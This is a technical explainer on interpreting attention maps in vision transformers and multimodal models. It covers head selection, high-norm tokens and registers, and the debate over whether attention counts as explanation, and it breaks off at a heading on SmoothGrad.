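The network with random weights has learned nothing, so its score of 22 is roughly what a mask gets by covering much of the image. A mask scattered at random over 60% of an image would score about 21 against an object that fills a quarter of it. The model trained with labels does little better than that, and DINO scores about twice as high. DINO's loss function isn't essential to this result, since the same transformer scored 46.3 with MoCo-v2 and 46.8 with SwAV, two other label-free training methods.

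Two details make the scores hard to reproduce or compare. Caron and colleagues illustrate the masks with the best head of each model, and the scores appear to refer to the same masks. If they chose that head by its overlap with the outlines, they used the same outlines to select the map and to score it. The appendix also repeats the same scores for 16-pixel patches but gives the share of mass as 80% instead of 60%. In the example above, an 80% share gives a mask of 143 patches and a 60% share gives 90, so the two are unlikely to have produced identical scores, and one percentage is probably a mistake.

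The scores also measure agreement with human outlines, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. DINO's class token isn't trained to predict a class, so the map has no class prediction to explain.

### The same cut at every layer

All of these scores come from the last layer. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) applied the 60% rule to every layer of six Base-size vision transformers. One was trained on class labels and another, CLIP, on image captions. DINO and MoCo-v3 were trained by comparing altered views of the same images, and MAE and BEiT by filling in hidden patches. The outlines came from two sets of about 5,000 annotated photographs, one from PartImageNet and one from COCO. Again, only the best head in each layer counted.

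In all six models, the overlap levelled off early, around layers 3 to 6. For the label-trained model and CLIP, it then dropped sharply near the middle of the network, where their attention maps turned into a few scattered bright patches that recurred across heads and layers. In the early and middle layers, these two models were much closer to the others. Maps from MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT matched the outlines about as well as DINO's.

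A transformer trained with labels does separate objects from their surroundings, but in earlier layers, so the last-layer masks in the DINO comparison miss it. The mass rule makes the drop in overlap steeper. If three patches hold 60% of the weight, the mask contains only those three, and its overlap with a ten-patch object can't exceed 0.3 even if all three lie on the object.

Walmer and colleagues also averaged each head's maps over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For DINO and MoCo-v3, many of the averages were blobs in the centre, which they attributed to photographers centring their subjects. Drawing the same central blob on every such photograph would therefore score fairly well, and a baseline with random weights doesn't account for that.

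Both studies used models that are now dated. More recent work addresses the same problem in multimodal language models, which convert an image into tokens, process them together with text tokens, and write an answer. These models have no class token to read a map from, so one takes a text token's row in an attention table and keeps the entries for the image tokens. A common model with seven billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 such maps for a single text token.

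### Selecting heads by spatial entropy

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for attention heads that locate the object described by a phrase, such as "third from right". They took each head's attention map from the last token of the phrase, because that token can attend to all the words before it. They selected heads by two criteria.

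The attention sum is the total weight that a head gives to the image:

S = Σᵢ aᵢ, over all image tokens i

The share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens varies because the text tokens receive the rest. Kang and colleagues averaged this share over 1,000 image-phrase pairs and sorted the heads by the result. Most heads had low values, and the researchers set the cut-off where the sorted curve bends most sharply, at 0.24 for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B.

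Spatial entropy measures how scattered a map is. One keeps the weights above the mean (the last rule in the table, with K = 0), groups them into components C₁, …, C_n with eight neighbours, and computes

H = −Σⱼ P(Cⱼ) log P(Cⱼ), where P(Cⱼ) = |Cⱼ| / Σₖ |Cₖ|

|Cⱼ| is the number of patches in a component. A single region gives H = 0, and two regions of equal size give log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The appendix states that H runs from 0 to 1, but the formula has no such ceiling, since four equal regions already give 1.39.

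The formula uses only the areas of the regions, not the weights inside them. In the example with the bright background patch, the weights above the mean form a block of ten patches and a single patch, so H is 0.30. The two regions hold the same amount of attention, but the single patch makes up only one eleventh of the area. A head gets a perfect 0 if it puts nearly all its image attention on one background patch, or if its above-average weights fill the left half of the image.

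Kang and colleagues reduced this risk by looking for heads that did well on many pairs. For each of the 1,000 pairs, they listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that had passed the first criterion, then ranked heads by how often they were listed. The maps of higher-ranked heads also tended to overlap more with the annotated objects, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every model. The top three became the "localization heads". To locate an object, the procedure smooths the three heads' maps, adds them, keeps the values above the mean, and draws a box around the largest region.

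The table shows the percentage of correct boxes for LLaVA-1.5-13B on the validation images of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases describing single objects. A box is correct if its overlap with the annotated box is at least one half.

| Criterion | Same heads for every image | New heads for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
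| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Either criterion works poorly on its own. Choosing new heads for each image lowers the score by 20 points, presumably because on any one image some heads cluster neatly around the wrong thing. For comparison, Shikra-13B, a model trained to output boxes, scored 87.8, and the best earlier method without such training scored 65.0.

Averaged over ten models, the overlap of the final masks with the annotated objects rose from 64.5 with one attention head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five.

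These figures show that a few heads contain the object's location, but not that the model uses those heads to answer. When asked for the coordinates directly, LLaVA-1.5-13B got 5.3% of boxes right on a related set of photographs, while its localization heads got 84.3% right on the same set. Kang and colleagues suggest that the heads may support ordinary text generation only indirectly.

### Averaging all heads and subtracting the mean map

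Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, took the opposite approach and kept every head. Their method, attend-and-segment, works on the text that the model writes. For each output token i, it averages the image weights over all layers and heads to get a map Aᵢ, and then subtracts the average map of the whole answer:

Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ − (1/r) Σⱼ Aⱼ

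where r is the number of tokens in the answer. Some background patches get high weights no matter which word the model is writing, and the subtraction cancels them. Suppose a background patch has 0.20 for every word, while a patch on the dog has 0.02 for the word "dog" and 0.005 on average. After the subtraction the background patch is at 0 and the dog patch at 0.015, so the peak has moved to the dog. The same step would weaken the dog if the whole answer were about it, since its average would then be high too.

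Cao and colleagues pass the highest point of the attention map to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines the object at a given point, instead of applying a threshold to the map. They found the attention too sparse to outline an object by itself, and passing SAM the whole map instead of the peak lowered the main score from 46.6 to 36.5.

That score is mask recall on a task in which the model describes a photograph and marks each thing it mentions. Both the phrase and the mask have to match the annotation. The table gives results on the validation images. DiffLMM, Cao and colleagues' own model, adds features from an image generator, and GLaMM was trained on annotated masks.

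| Method | Mask recall |
|---|---|
| GLaMM | 41.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with attend-and-segment | 44.2 |
| DiffLMM with attend-and-segment | 46.6 |
| DiffLMM, without subtracting the mean map | 44.1 |
| DiffLMM, single heads (average of 16) | 18.4 |

GLaMM's masks fitted the objects better than DiffLMM's, with an average overlap of 66.3 against 61.2. The peaks were also less reliable than one might expect from the recall. In a separate test on COCO, the peak fell on an object of the right category 34% of the time for LLaVA-1.5 and 40% for DiffLMM, compared with 11% for random points.

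### Why the two methods disagree

Single heads have given excellent results in some tests and much worse results than the average of all heads in others, but the tests chose heads differently. Cao and colleagues tried 16 heads from a fixed grid (heads 1, 9, 17 and 25 in layers 1, 9, 17 and 25), without selecting them for performance, and their scores ranged from 4.3 to 34.3. If only a handful of a thousand heads locate objects, a grid of 16 will probably miss them all. Cao and colleagues did see sharper maps in certain middle-layer heads, but considered it infeasible to match heads to objects without annotations. Kang and colleagues' criteria offer a way to pick such heads without annotated masks, so the grid's poor score isn't evidence against those criteria.

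These results don't show that selection is better than averaging, because the two studies score different tasks and read the attention from different tokens. One uses the end of a given phrase, and the other uses a word the model has just written. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same model and the same phrases, with the mean map subtracted in both. Kang and colleagues' results got worse when they went from three heads to five, which suggests that extra heads add noise, but they did not subtract a mean map, which might have removed some of it.

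SAM draws the outlines of the final masks in both studies, and Kang and colleagues prompt it with their box. A sharp edge in a mask therefore doesn't show that the attention had a sharp edge. The same was true of the colour program that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013. The box accuracies don't have this problem, because Kang and colleagues compute the boxes from the attention alone.

### Summing or averaging within a region

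Once the regions are fixed, people often want to rank them. The total attention in a region R is S_R = Σ αᵢ over its patches, and the average is M_R = S_R / |R|, where |R| is the number of patches. In the example with the bright patch, the object and the background patch both have a total of 0.20, so they rank equally by total. The object's average is 0.02 and the background patch's is 0.20, so by average the background patch is ten times as important.

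The choice matters even more in driving models whose tokens represent scene elements, such as a vehicle or a short piece of lane, instead of patches, because some categories then have far more tokens than others. The numbers below are invented.

| Category | Tokens | Weight per token | Sum | Rank by sum | Rank by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane pieces | 60 | 0.008 | 0.48 | 1 | 4 |
| Vehicles | 8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 2 | 3 |
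| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3 | 1 |
| Traffic light | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 4 | 2 |

The same weights show the model attending most to the road when they are summed by category, and most to the pedestrian when they are averaged. The sum gives each category's total share of the attention, so it favours categories with many tokens. Perfectly even attention would give the lane pieces 60/70, or 86%, so their 48% is less than expected from their number alone. The average corrects for the number of tokens, but it can make a category look minor when its many small weights add up to most of what the layer passes on.

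Both measures depend on how the designer divided the scene. If every lane piece were split in two and each half kept the whole piece's pre-softmax score, the lanes' total would rise from 0.48 to 0.65 and the pedestrian's would fall from 0.12 to 0.08, even though the scene is unchanged.

The threshold has a similar effect on an image grid. In the example without the bright patch, the object region has a sum of 0.30 and an average of 0.03. A looser threshold that adds 20 surrounding patches raises the sum to 0.38 and lowers the average to 0.013. Because the two scores move in opposite directions, a ranking of regions is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported.

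## Why raw attention highlights irrelevant patches

Reading a raw attention map as a map of importance assumes that each token still describes the patch it came from, that a high weight means a large contribution, and that the model uses what it takes from a patch to produce its output. Researchers have found exceptions to all three assumptions, and any one exception can make a patch look important when its content had little or no effect on the prediction.

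### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

DINO's attention maps traced objects so well that other researchers built object-finding algorithms on the model. One of these, LOST, worked badly on DINO's successor, DINOv2. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) linked the problem to isolated bright patches in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly in plain backgrounds. The team found similar patches in DeiT-III, which is trained on class labels, and in OpenCLIP, which is trained on image captions. Of the models they examined, only the original DINO lacked them.

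The bright patches in DINOv2 belonged to tokens with an unusually large norm (the length of the token's vector). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, the cut-off Darcet and colleagues chose for high-norm tokens. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Their patches closely resembled neighbouring ones, so the model could probably discard their content without losing much information.

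To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. Some models predicted local information, such as the token's position in the image or the pixels of its patch. Others classified the whole image.

| Task for the linear model | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position, % correct | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
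| Type of aircraft, % correct | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car, % correct | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet class, % correct | 65.8 | 69.0 |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. If the class token attends to one of these tokens, the attention map highlights empty background, even though the information may concern an aircraft on the other side of the image. The background patch with a weight of 0.20 in the previous section's example behaves like one of these tokens.

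Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to put this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers. These have learned starting values, belong to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. When they trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 from scratch with four registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three, and a single register was enough to clear the visible bright patches in DINOv2. Classification accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. LOST's object-finding score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP.

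### Moving the bright patches

Retraining a large model just to clean its attention maps takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for where high-norm tokens originate in an already trained model, OpenCLIP's Base version. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the largest norms jumped after the small nonlinear network in layer 6, and the class token's attention to single patches rose right afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the affected patches, and these neurons were active on every affected patch, regardless of its position in the image. The timing fits Walmer and colleagues' observation that CLIP's attention turns into a few scattered bright patches near the middle of the network.

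Jiang and colleagues then edited these neurons while the model was running. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. They could also arrange the bright patches in the shape of a heart. Editing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

Jiang and colleagues also used the same edit to move the high norms out of the image patches altogether. They appended an extra token filled with zeros, which they call a test-time register, and sent the activations there. The attention maps then looked as clean as those of a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 71.3% before and after the edit. When they set the neurons to zero instead of moving their activity, accuracy fell by about 20%.

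The model therefore depends on the high-norm tokens but not on which patches they occupy. This is strong evidence against treating the location of these bright patches as an explanation, because it comes from an intervention and not just from looking at maps. It also suggests that hiding such a patch would often change little, since the model could use another redundant patch, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

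Another experiment confirms that a token loses its local content when it takes on this role. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object so that the model reads the word instead of recognizing the object. Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing and report that this made the model 43% more robust to the attack. Those patches would then have been among the brightest on the attention map, even though the model had less access to the writing on them.

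### Which of the original claims held

Darcet and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on one model, the largest DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models, including Swin and PVT, two families of hierarchical transformers that process the image at several resolutions and have no class token.

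| Original claim | Result of the reassessment |
|---|---|
| Bright patches in attention maps are high-norm tokens | True for the largest DINOv2, but some bright patches in DINOv2-Large have an ordinary norm |
| High-norm tokens come with large models | They also occur in small versions of DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and PVT |
| They sit on patches that resemble their neighbours | True for the largest DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, weak in Swin and absent in PVT |
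| They contain little local information | True for pixels in the ordinary vision transformers, mixed for position |
| They contain global information | True for the largest DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, reversed in PVT |
| Registers remove the bright patches | Confirmed for DINOv2, the only one of the models available with registers |

The correction about model size is smaller than it looks, because Darcet and colleagues tied high-norm tokens to large models only within the DINOv2 family and had already noted them in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. Baxevanakis and colleagues add that OpenCLIP-Base has at least as many as a much larger OpenCLIP model.

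The finding that some bright patches have an ordinary norm matters more for anyone using attention maps, because a tool that detects only high-norm patches would miss them. Nobody has yet explained these ordinary-norm patches. Jiang and colleagues did report high-norm tokens in DINOv2-Large, so that model may have both kinds of bright patch.

The results on local information are less clear than Baxevanakis and colleagues' summary suggests. In the largest DINOv2, a linear model recovered the position of 45.5% of ordinary tokens and 7.6% of high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP-Base, the figures were 6.8% and 8.2%, slightly higher for the high-norm tokens, although the wrong guesses for those tokens were further off. Baxevanakis and colleagues also classed the top 2% of tokens by norm as high-norm in every model. This rule labels some tokens as high-norm in any model, even DINOv2-Small, which has no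 separate high-norm group.

In one PVT model, the linear model recovered the position of every high-norm token. This would happen automatically if these tokens always occurred in the same spot, so the result may reflect where they are more than what they contain. Either way, Darcet and colleagues' account of reused background patches holds best for ordinary vision transformers and doesn't apply to hierarchical ones.

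### A high weight with a small contribution

Even if every token still described its own patch, a patch with a high attention weight could have little effect on the class score, because an attention layer passes on the weight multiplied by the value vector. If the value vector is short, the product is small even with a large weight. If the vector is long but points in a direction that later layers don't use, the product doesn't affect the score.

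In the invented example below, the class token takes information from three patches. Each patch's value is two numbers, and the dog score depends only on the first.

| Patch | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Added to the dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.06 |
| Grass | 0.3 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.2) | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | (5, 1) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 |

The attention map is brightest on the wall and darkest on the dog, but the dog provides almost 90% of the dog score. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would correct the wall's high ranking, because the wall's product is only 0.08. But it would rank the grass first, at 1.2, even though the grass adds nothing to the score. A map that uses value vectors must therefore also account for which directions matter to the output, and that depends on all the later layers.

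Two patches can also cancel each other out. If one adds 2 to the score and another with the same attention weight subtracts 2, both look important on the attention map, but hiding both at once would leave the score unchanged.

### Similar attention, different answers

In *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of medical scans to study the role of values. Each pair shows the same patient with and without a contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues stand out. The scans are aligned, so patches in the same position show the same anatomy. The collection covers liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI, with about 85,000 questions on 3,295 patients, such as whether a slice contains a lesion.

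Zhao and colleagues selected questions that a multimodal language model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan, and compared its attention maps for the two scans. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same proportions and 0 for maps that share no bright patches. The average similarity was 0.72 on brain scans and 0.69 on breast scans for Qwen3-VL, and 0.71 and 0.74 for MedGemma, a medical model. Someone who saw only the maps would have had little reason to expect that one answer was wrong and the other right.

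These figures show that the maps were similar, but not that they were nearly identical. Attention weights are never negative, which raises cosine similarity. A completely even map has a similarity of 0.71 to any map whose standard deviation equals its mean, even one with clear peaks. Zhao and colleagues also measured similarity only for pairs with one wrong and one right answer. Without the same figure for pairs with two right answers, it is hard to tell whether attention shifted unusually when the answer was wrong.

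They next gave the plain scan the attention weights from the contrast scan and kept its own values. In a second test, they gave it the contrast scan's values and kept its own attention weights. They also ran both tests with the two scans' roles switched. The table shows the change in accuracy on liver CT, in percentage points.

| Exchange | Qwen3-VL | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast attention into the plain scan | +22.4 | +34.8 |
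| Contrast values into the plain scan | +37.6 | +57.8 |
| Plain attention into the contrast scan | −8.0 | −12.3 |
| Plain values into the contrast scan | −24.9 | −32.1 |

In both models and both directions, exchanging values changed more answers than exchanging attention weights. The pattern was the same for brain and breast scans. Exchanging values still improved results for the plain scan after Zhao and colleagues added noise to its attention weights. But attention also mattered, since changing it alone corrected between a fifth and a third of the wrong liver answers.

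The way the questions were selected complicates the comparison. The model's original answers were all wrong for the plain scan and all right for the contrast scan, so any disturbance that changed accuracy could only raise it for the plain scan and lower it for the contrast scan. Exchanging values may simply disturb the model more than exchanging attention weights does. Substituting values from an unrelated patient would help distinguish a larger disturbance from a real transfer of evidence.

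The values also differ, as expected, because the two scans are different images and the contrast agent changes how the tissue looks. The study shows that an attention map can indicate where a model took information from without indicating whether that information was good.

### Finding the evidence and failing to use it

A model may also attend to the right place in an image and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several families of multimodal models on questions about images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers, the marked region received more attention per token than the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly.

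When Liu and colleagues used the deep-layer attention to highlight these regions and ran the model again, accuracy improved. This suggests that the models had found useful evidence the first time but underused it. In one failure, a model named the wrong product feature. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the brand and that feature often appearing together in the model's training text. The attention map highlighted the right region, but it would have been a poor explanation of the answer, which probably came from an association between words.

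### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about whether attention weights explain outputs concerns text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain outputs, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and a model that attended to different words should give a different output.

Most of their models had a recurrent encoder, which processes a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, followed by a single attention layer. They ranked the words by attention and by gradient and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on the order of about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only about 0.1. Attention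 rankings agreed no better with rankings based on the effect of leaving out each word, but the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed considerably more with each other.

To test whether different attention would give a different output, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times, which often changed the prediction very little. They then used optimization to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". The optimization moved it to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. A reader shown the second map would have explained the same prediction quite differently.

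This is possible because the encoder mixes information between words. Suppose every word's encoded vector contributes −3 to a review's sentiment score. Any set of weights that sums to one then gives −3, so changing the attention doesn't change the score. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that processes each word separately, τ on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Shuffling the attention weights also had large effects in one medical task, for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words are enough to identify them.

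Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights from parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, so a second map with the same prediction doesn't make the first one false.

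Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two news tasks, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks, since attention that a model doesn't need can't explain much. They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. In some cases the attention varied a lot between runs, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.

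Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete rival models to give the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This was harder than altering single texts, but on all four remaining tasks the rivals matched the original F1 scores with clearly different attention. The results confirmed that quite different attention weights can produce equivalent predictions, at least in these text classifiers.

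Their strongest evidence for attention came from another test. They froze the weights from each model and used them to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the original weights mark informative words, they should help this network more than the rivals' weights do. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
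|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the rivals' on three tasks and equally useful for anaemia, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. A model could attend to informative words but base its decision on information that the encoder had already spread across the whole text. The test is therefore better evidence that attention identifies relevant input than that it faithfully explains the model's decision.

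Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly wrote that their results should give pause to anyone seeking one true and faithful interpretation from attention, but that the results don't invalidate work that aims for plausible explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace did not regard gradients as the truth against which to judge attention, and they limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent models.

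How easy it is to find different attention weights that give the same prediction may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to answering questions and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention for these tasks. A classifier reduces a long text to a single number, and many different attention weights can produce the same number, while the answer to a question is often in one place in the text.

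None of this settles the matter for vision transformers, which have many attention layers instead of one. The argument about mixing still applies, because patch tokens exchange information in every layer. Jiang and colleagues' edit also resembles the altered attention in the text experiments. It visibly changed OpenCLIP's attention maps but not its accuracy, although equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same answer for every image.

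### Faint background, edges and attention sinks

Some unwanted attention has a simpler cause. Softmax gives every patch a positive weight, even an irrelevant one. If ten object patches have scores 3 points higher than the other 186 patches, each object patch gets 20 times the weight of a background patch (0.052 compared with 0.0026). The background still receives 48% of the total attention because it has so many patches.

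Whole layers can also be uninformative. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer of their multimodal models spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and the next shallow layers gave the image little attention and showed no clear pattern. Including these layers when averaging all layers into one map makes the map paler without adding information about location.

A common explanation for stray bright patches is that they share edges or textures with the relevant object. Liu and colleagues suggest this for isolated spots in their maps: the image encoder may give such patches similar vectors, which then receive similar attention. This is plausible because a fence and a striped shirt can look alike at the scale of a patch. But they didn't test it, and a high-norm token would also appear as an isolated spot, so the cause can't be identified from the spot's appearance alone. Walmer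 and colleagues' results also showed that early layers don't always produce poor maps.

Multimodal models also have attention sinks, first described in language models, which are a few uninformative tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the attention. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Park and Han, 2026) cites earlier work that found sinks among image tokens, and its method suppresses them before using attention to locate the objects in a caption. Sinks probably arise partly because attention weights must sum to one. When no image token is useful to a head, its attention must still go somewhere, and placing it on a token with little effect on the output does little harm.

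High-norm tokens in vision transformers are closely related to sinks, and Jiang and colleagues use the term "sinks" for the patches brightened by the neurons they study. They also added test-time registers to a multimodal model and reported cleaner attention maps that better matched the model's text.

### What a threshold can remove

A threshold rule uses only the weights, so it can separate two patches only if their weights differ in the right direction.

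| Source of unwanted attention | Does a minimum weight remove it? |
|---|---|
| Small positive weights from softmax | Yes, if the object stands out |
| Nearly even attention in a layer | Yes, once averaged with informative layers |
| High-norm tokens and attention sinks | No, they are often brighter than the object |
| Patches that share edges or textures with the object | Only if they are dimmer than the object |
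| Short or irrelevant value vectors | No, the weights don't show them |
| Information mixed between tokens | No, the weights don't show it |

In the softmax example, a cut-off at the mean plus two standard deviations keeps exactly the ten object patches, while the 60%-mass rule again includes some background. Averaging an informative layer with a perfectly even one doesn't change the standard-deviation mask, because it halves both the standard deviation and every patch's distance from the mean. The mass rule would include even more of the background.

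Removing sinks requires an upper limit on attention weight instead of a lower one. In the previous section's example, the bright patch had a weight of 0.20 and each object patch 0.02, so removing everything above ten times the average weight, about 0.051, would remove the bright patch and keep the object. But the same limit would delete the whole object in the softmax example, where each object patch has a weight of 0.052. An upper limit therefore has to be combined with some other sign that a bright patch is uninformative, such as a high norm or dim neighbours, and filters based on neighbouring patches also have weaknesses.

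Neither a minimum nor a maximum weight reliably corrects the example with the wall, the grass and the dog. Any minimum that keeps the dog, at 0.1, also keeps the wall and the grass, and a maximum that removed both would do so only by luck. Kim and Canny's masking test can catch such errors because it checks the output, but it doesn't identify their cause. The 62% and 58% of regions that they found spurious could include faint background, roadside texture and places that the later layers ignored. High-norm tokens are a less likely cause, since researchers have described them in transformers and Kim and Canny's network was convolutional and recurrent.

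## Gradient-based maps and their combination with attention

In the previous section's example, a wall received 60% of the class token's attention but added almost nothing to the dog score. Gradients can correct such errors, but they can mislead when a network is saturated or responds unevenly to small changes. Researchers have therefore changed how and where they compute gradients, and have also used gradients to correct attention weights.

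### Attention and gradients in a one-layer model

Lopardo and colleagues derived the exact relation between attention and gradients for a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear classifier on top. In a single head, let αₜ be the weight that the class token gives to token t, and let sₜ be the amount that the token would add to the class score if it had all the weight. The score is y = Σ αₜsₜ, and its gradient with respect to the token's vector is

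αₜ [ u + (sₜ − y) w ]

The vectors u and w are the same for every token. The term with u comes from changes to the token's value, and the term with w from changes to its attention score. With several heads, the gradient is the average over the heads. The equation has the same form as the one for the simplified steering network.

An attention map shows only αₜ. If every token has a typical value, so that sₜ is close to y, the gradient reduces to αₜu. Its length is then proportional to αₜ, so a map of gradient lengths ranks the tokens of that head exactly as attention does. Lopardo and colleagues think the shared factor αₜ explains part of the correlation that others have measured between attention and gradients. But the gradient also has a direction. Multiplying it by the token's own vector, with the attention weights held fixed, gives αₜsₜ, the token's exact contribution to the score, which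 can be negative.

The table applies this to the wall, the grass and the dog, where y is 0.56.

| Patch | Attention αₜ | Effect through attention αₜ(sₜ − y) | Contribution αₜsₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grass | 0.3 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

More attention to the dog would raise the score, and more attention to the wall or grass would lower it. The dog ranks first in both gradient columns but last by attention.

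Averaging attention over heads also loses whether each head raises or lowers the score. If two heads each give a patch a weight of 0.6, and one raises the score while the other lowers it by the same amount, the average weight is 0.6 but the total contribution is zero.

Lopardo and colleagues found that the product αₜsₜ also appears in the explanations from LIME, a method that removes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. LIME subtracts the same product computed for the token that replaces the removed word, so a word gets almost no importance if its replacement contributes as much as it did.

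The model has no skip connections and no nonlinear steps outside the attention layer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the correlation with attention may not hold in deeper networks.

### Integrated Gradients

Multiplying gradient by input gives nothing when the score is saturated, because the gradient is zero. *Integrated Gradients*, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and fades in the real image x. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change:

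IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

Suppose a lane marking and a kerb each indicate a turn of 4 degrees, and the network adds the two values but caps the result at 4. The sum is 8, which is above the cap, so both gradients are zero. But during the first half of the fade-in, the sum is below the cap and both gradients are 1. Each cue's average gradient over the whole fade-in is 0.5, so each is credited with 0.5 × 4 = 2 degrees, which adds up to the full 4-degree turn.

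The method doesn't handle every kind of redundancy this well. Suppose the steering angle is the larger of two values, 4 degrees for the marking and 3.9 for the kerb. If both fade in together, the marking's value is larger throughout, so the marking is credited with all 4 degrees. If the kerb fades in first and then the marking, the kerb is credited with 3.9 degrees and the marking with 0.1. Both attributions are complete, since each adds up to 4 degrees, but the split depends on the path.

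Integrated Gradients is often recommended because it follows from a list of reasonable requirements. For example, a pixel that doesn't affect the function's output must get zero attribution, and two networks that compute the same function must get the same map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs also assume the type of attribution and the path, so they don't justify using the straight path. The user also still has to choose a baseline.

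With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no attribution however much it matters. In an example from *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), the map for a black beetle highlights the bright background and leaves the middle of the beetle dark. *XRAI* instead averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline. A pixel's distances from black and white always add up to the full brightness range, so its brightness alone can't exclude it.

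Kapishnikov and colleagues used an artificial function of two pixels to show another weakness. The function's score is 1 when both pixels have a brightness of 127. At every other point of a coarse grid, the score is a random value of at most 0.5, and scores between grid points are smoothly interpolated. At the peak, both pixels are equally important because changing either one sharply lowers the score, but the plain gradient is zero for both. Integrated Gradients sometimes assigned zero importance to one of them because it averages gradients along a path, and random values far from the actual image affected that average.

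### SmoothGrad

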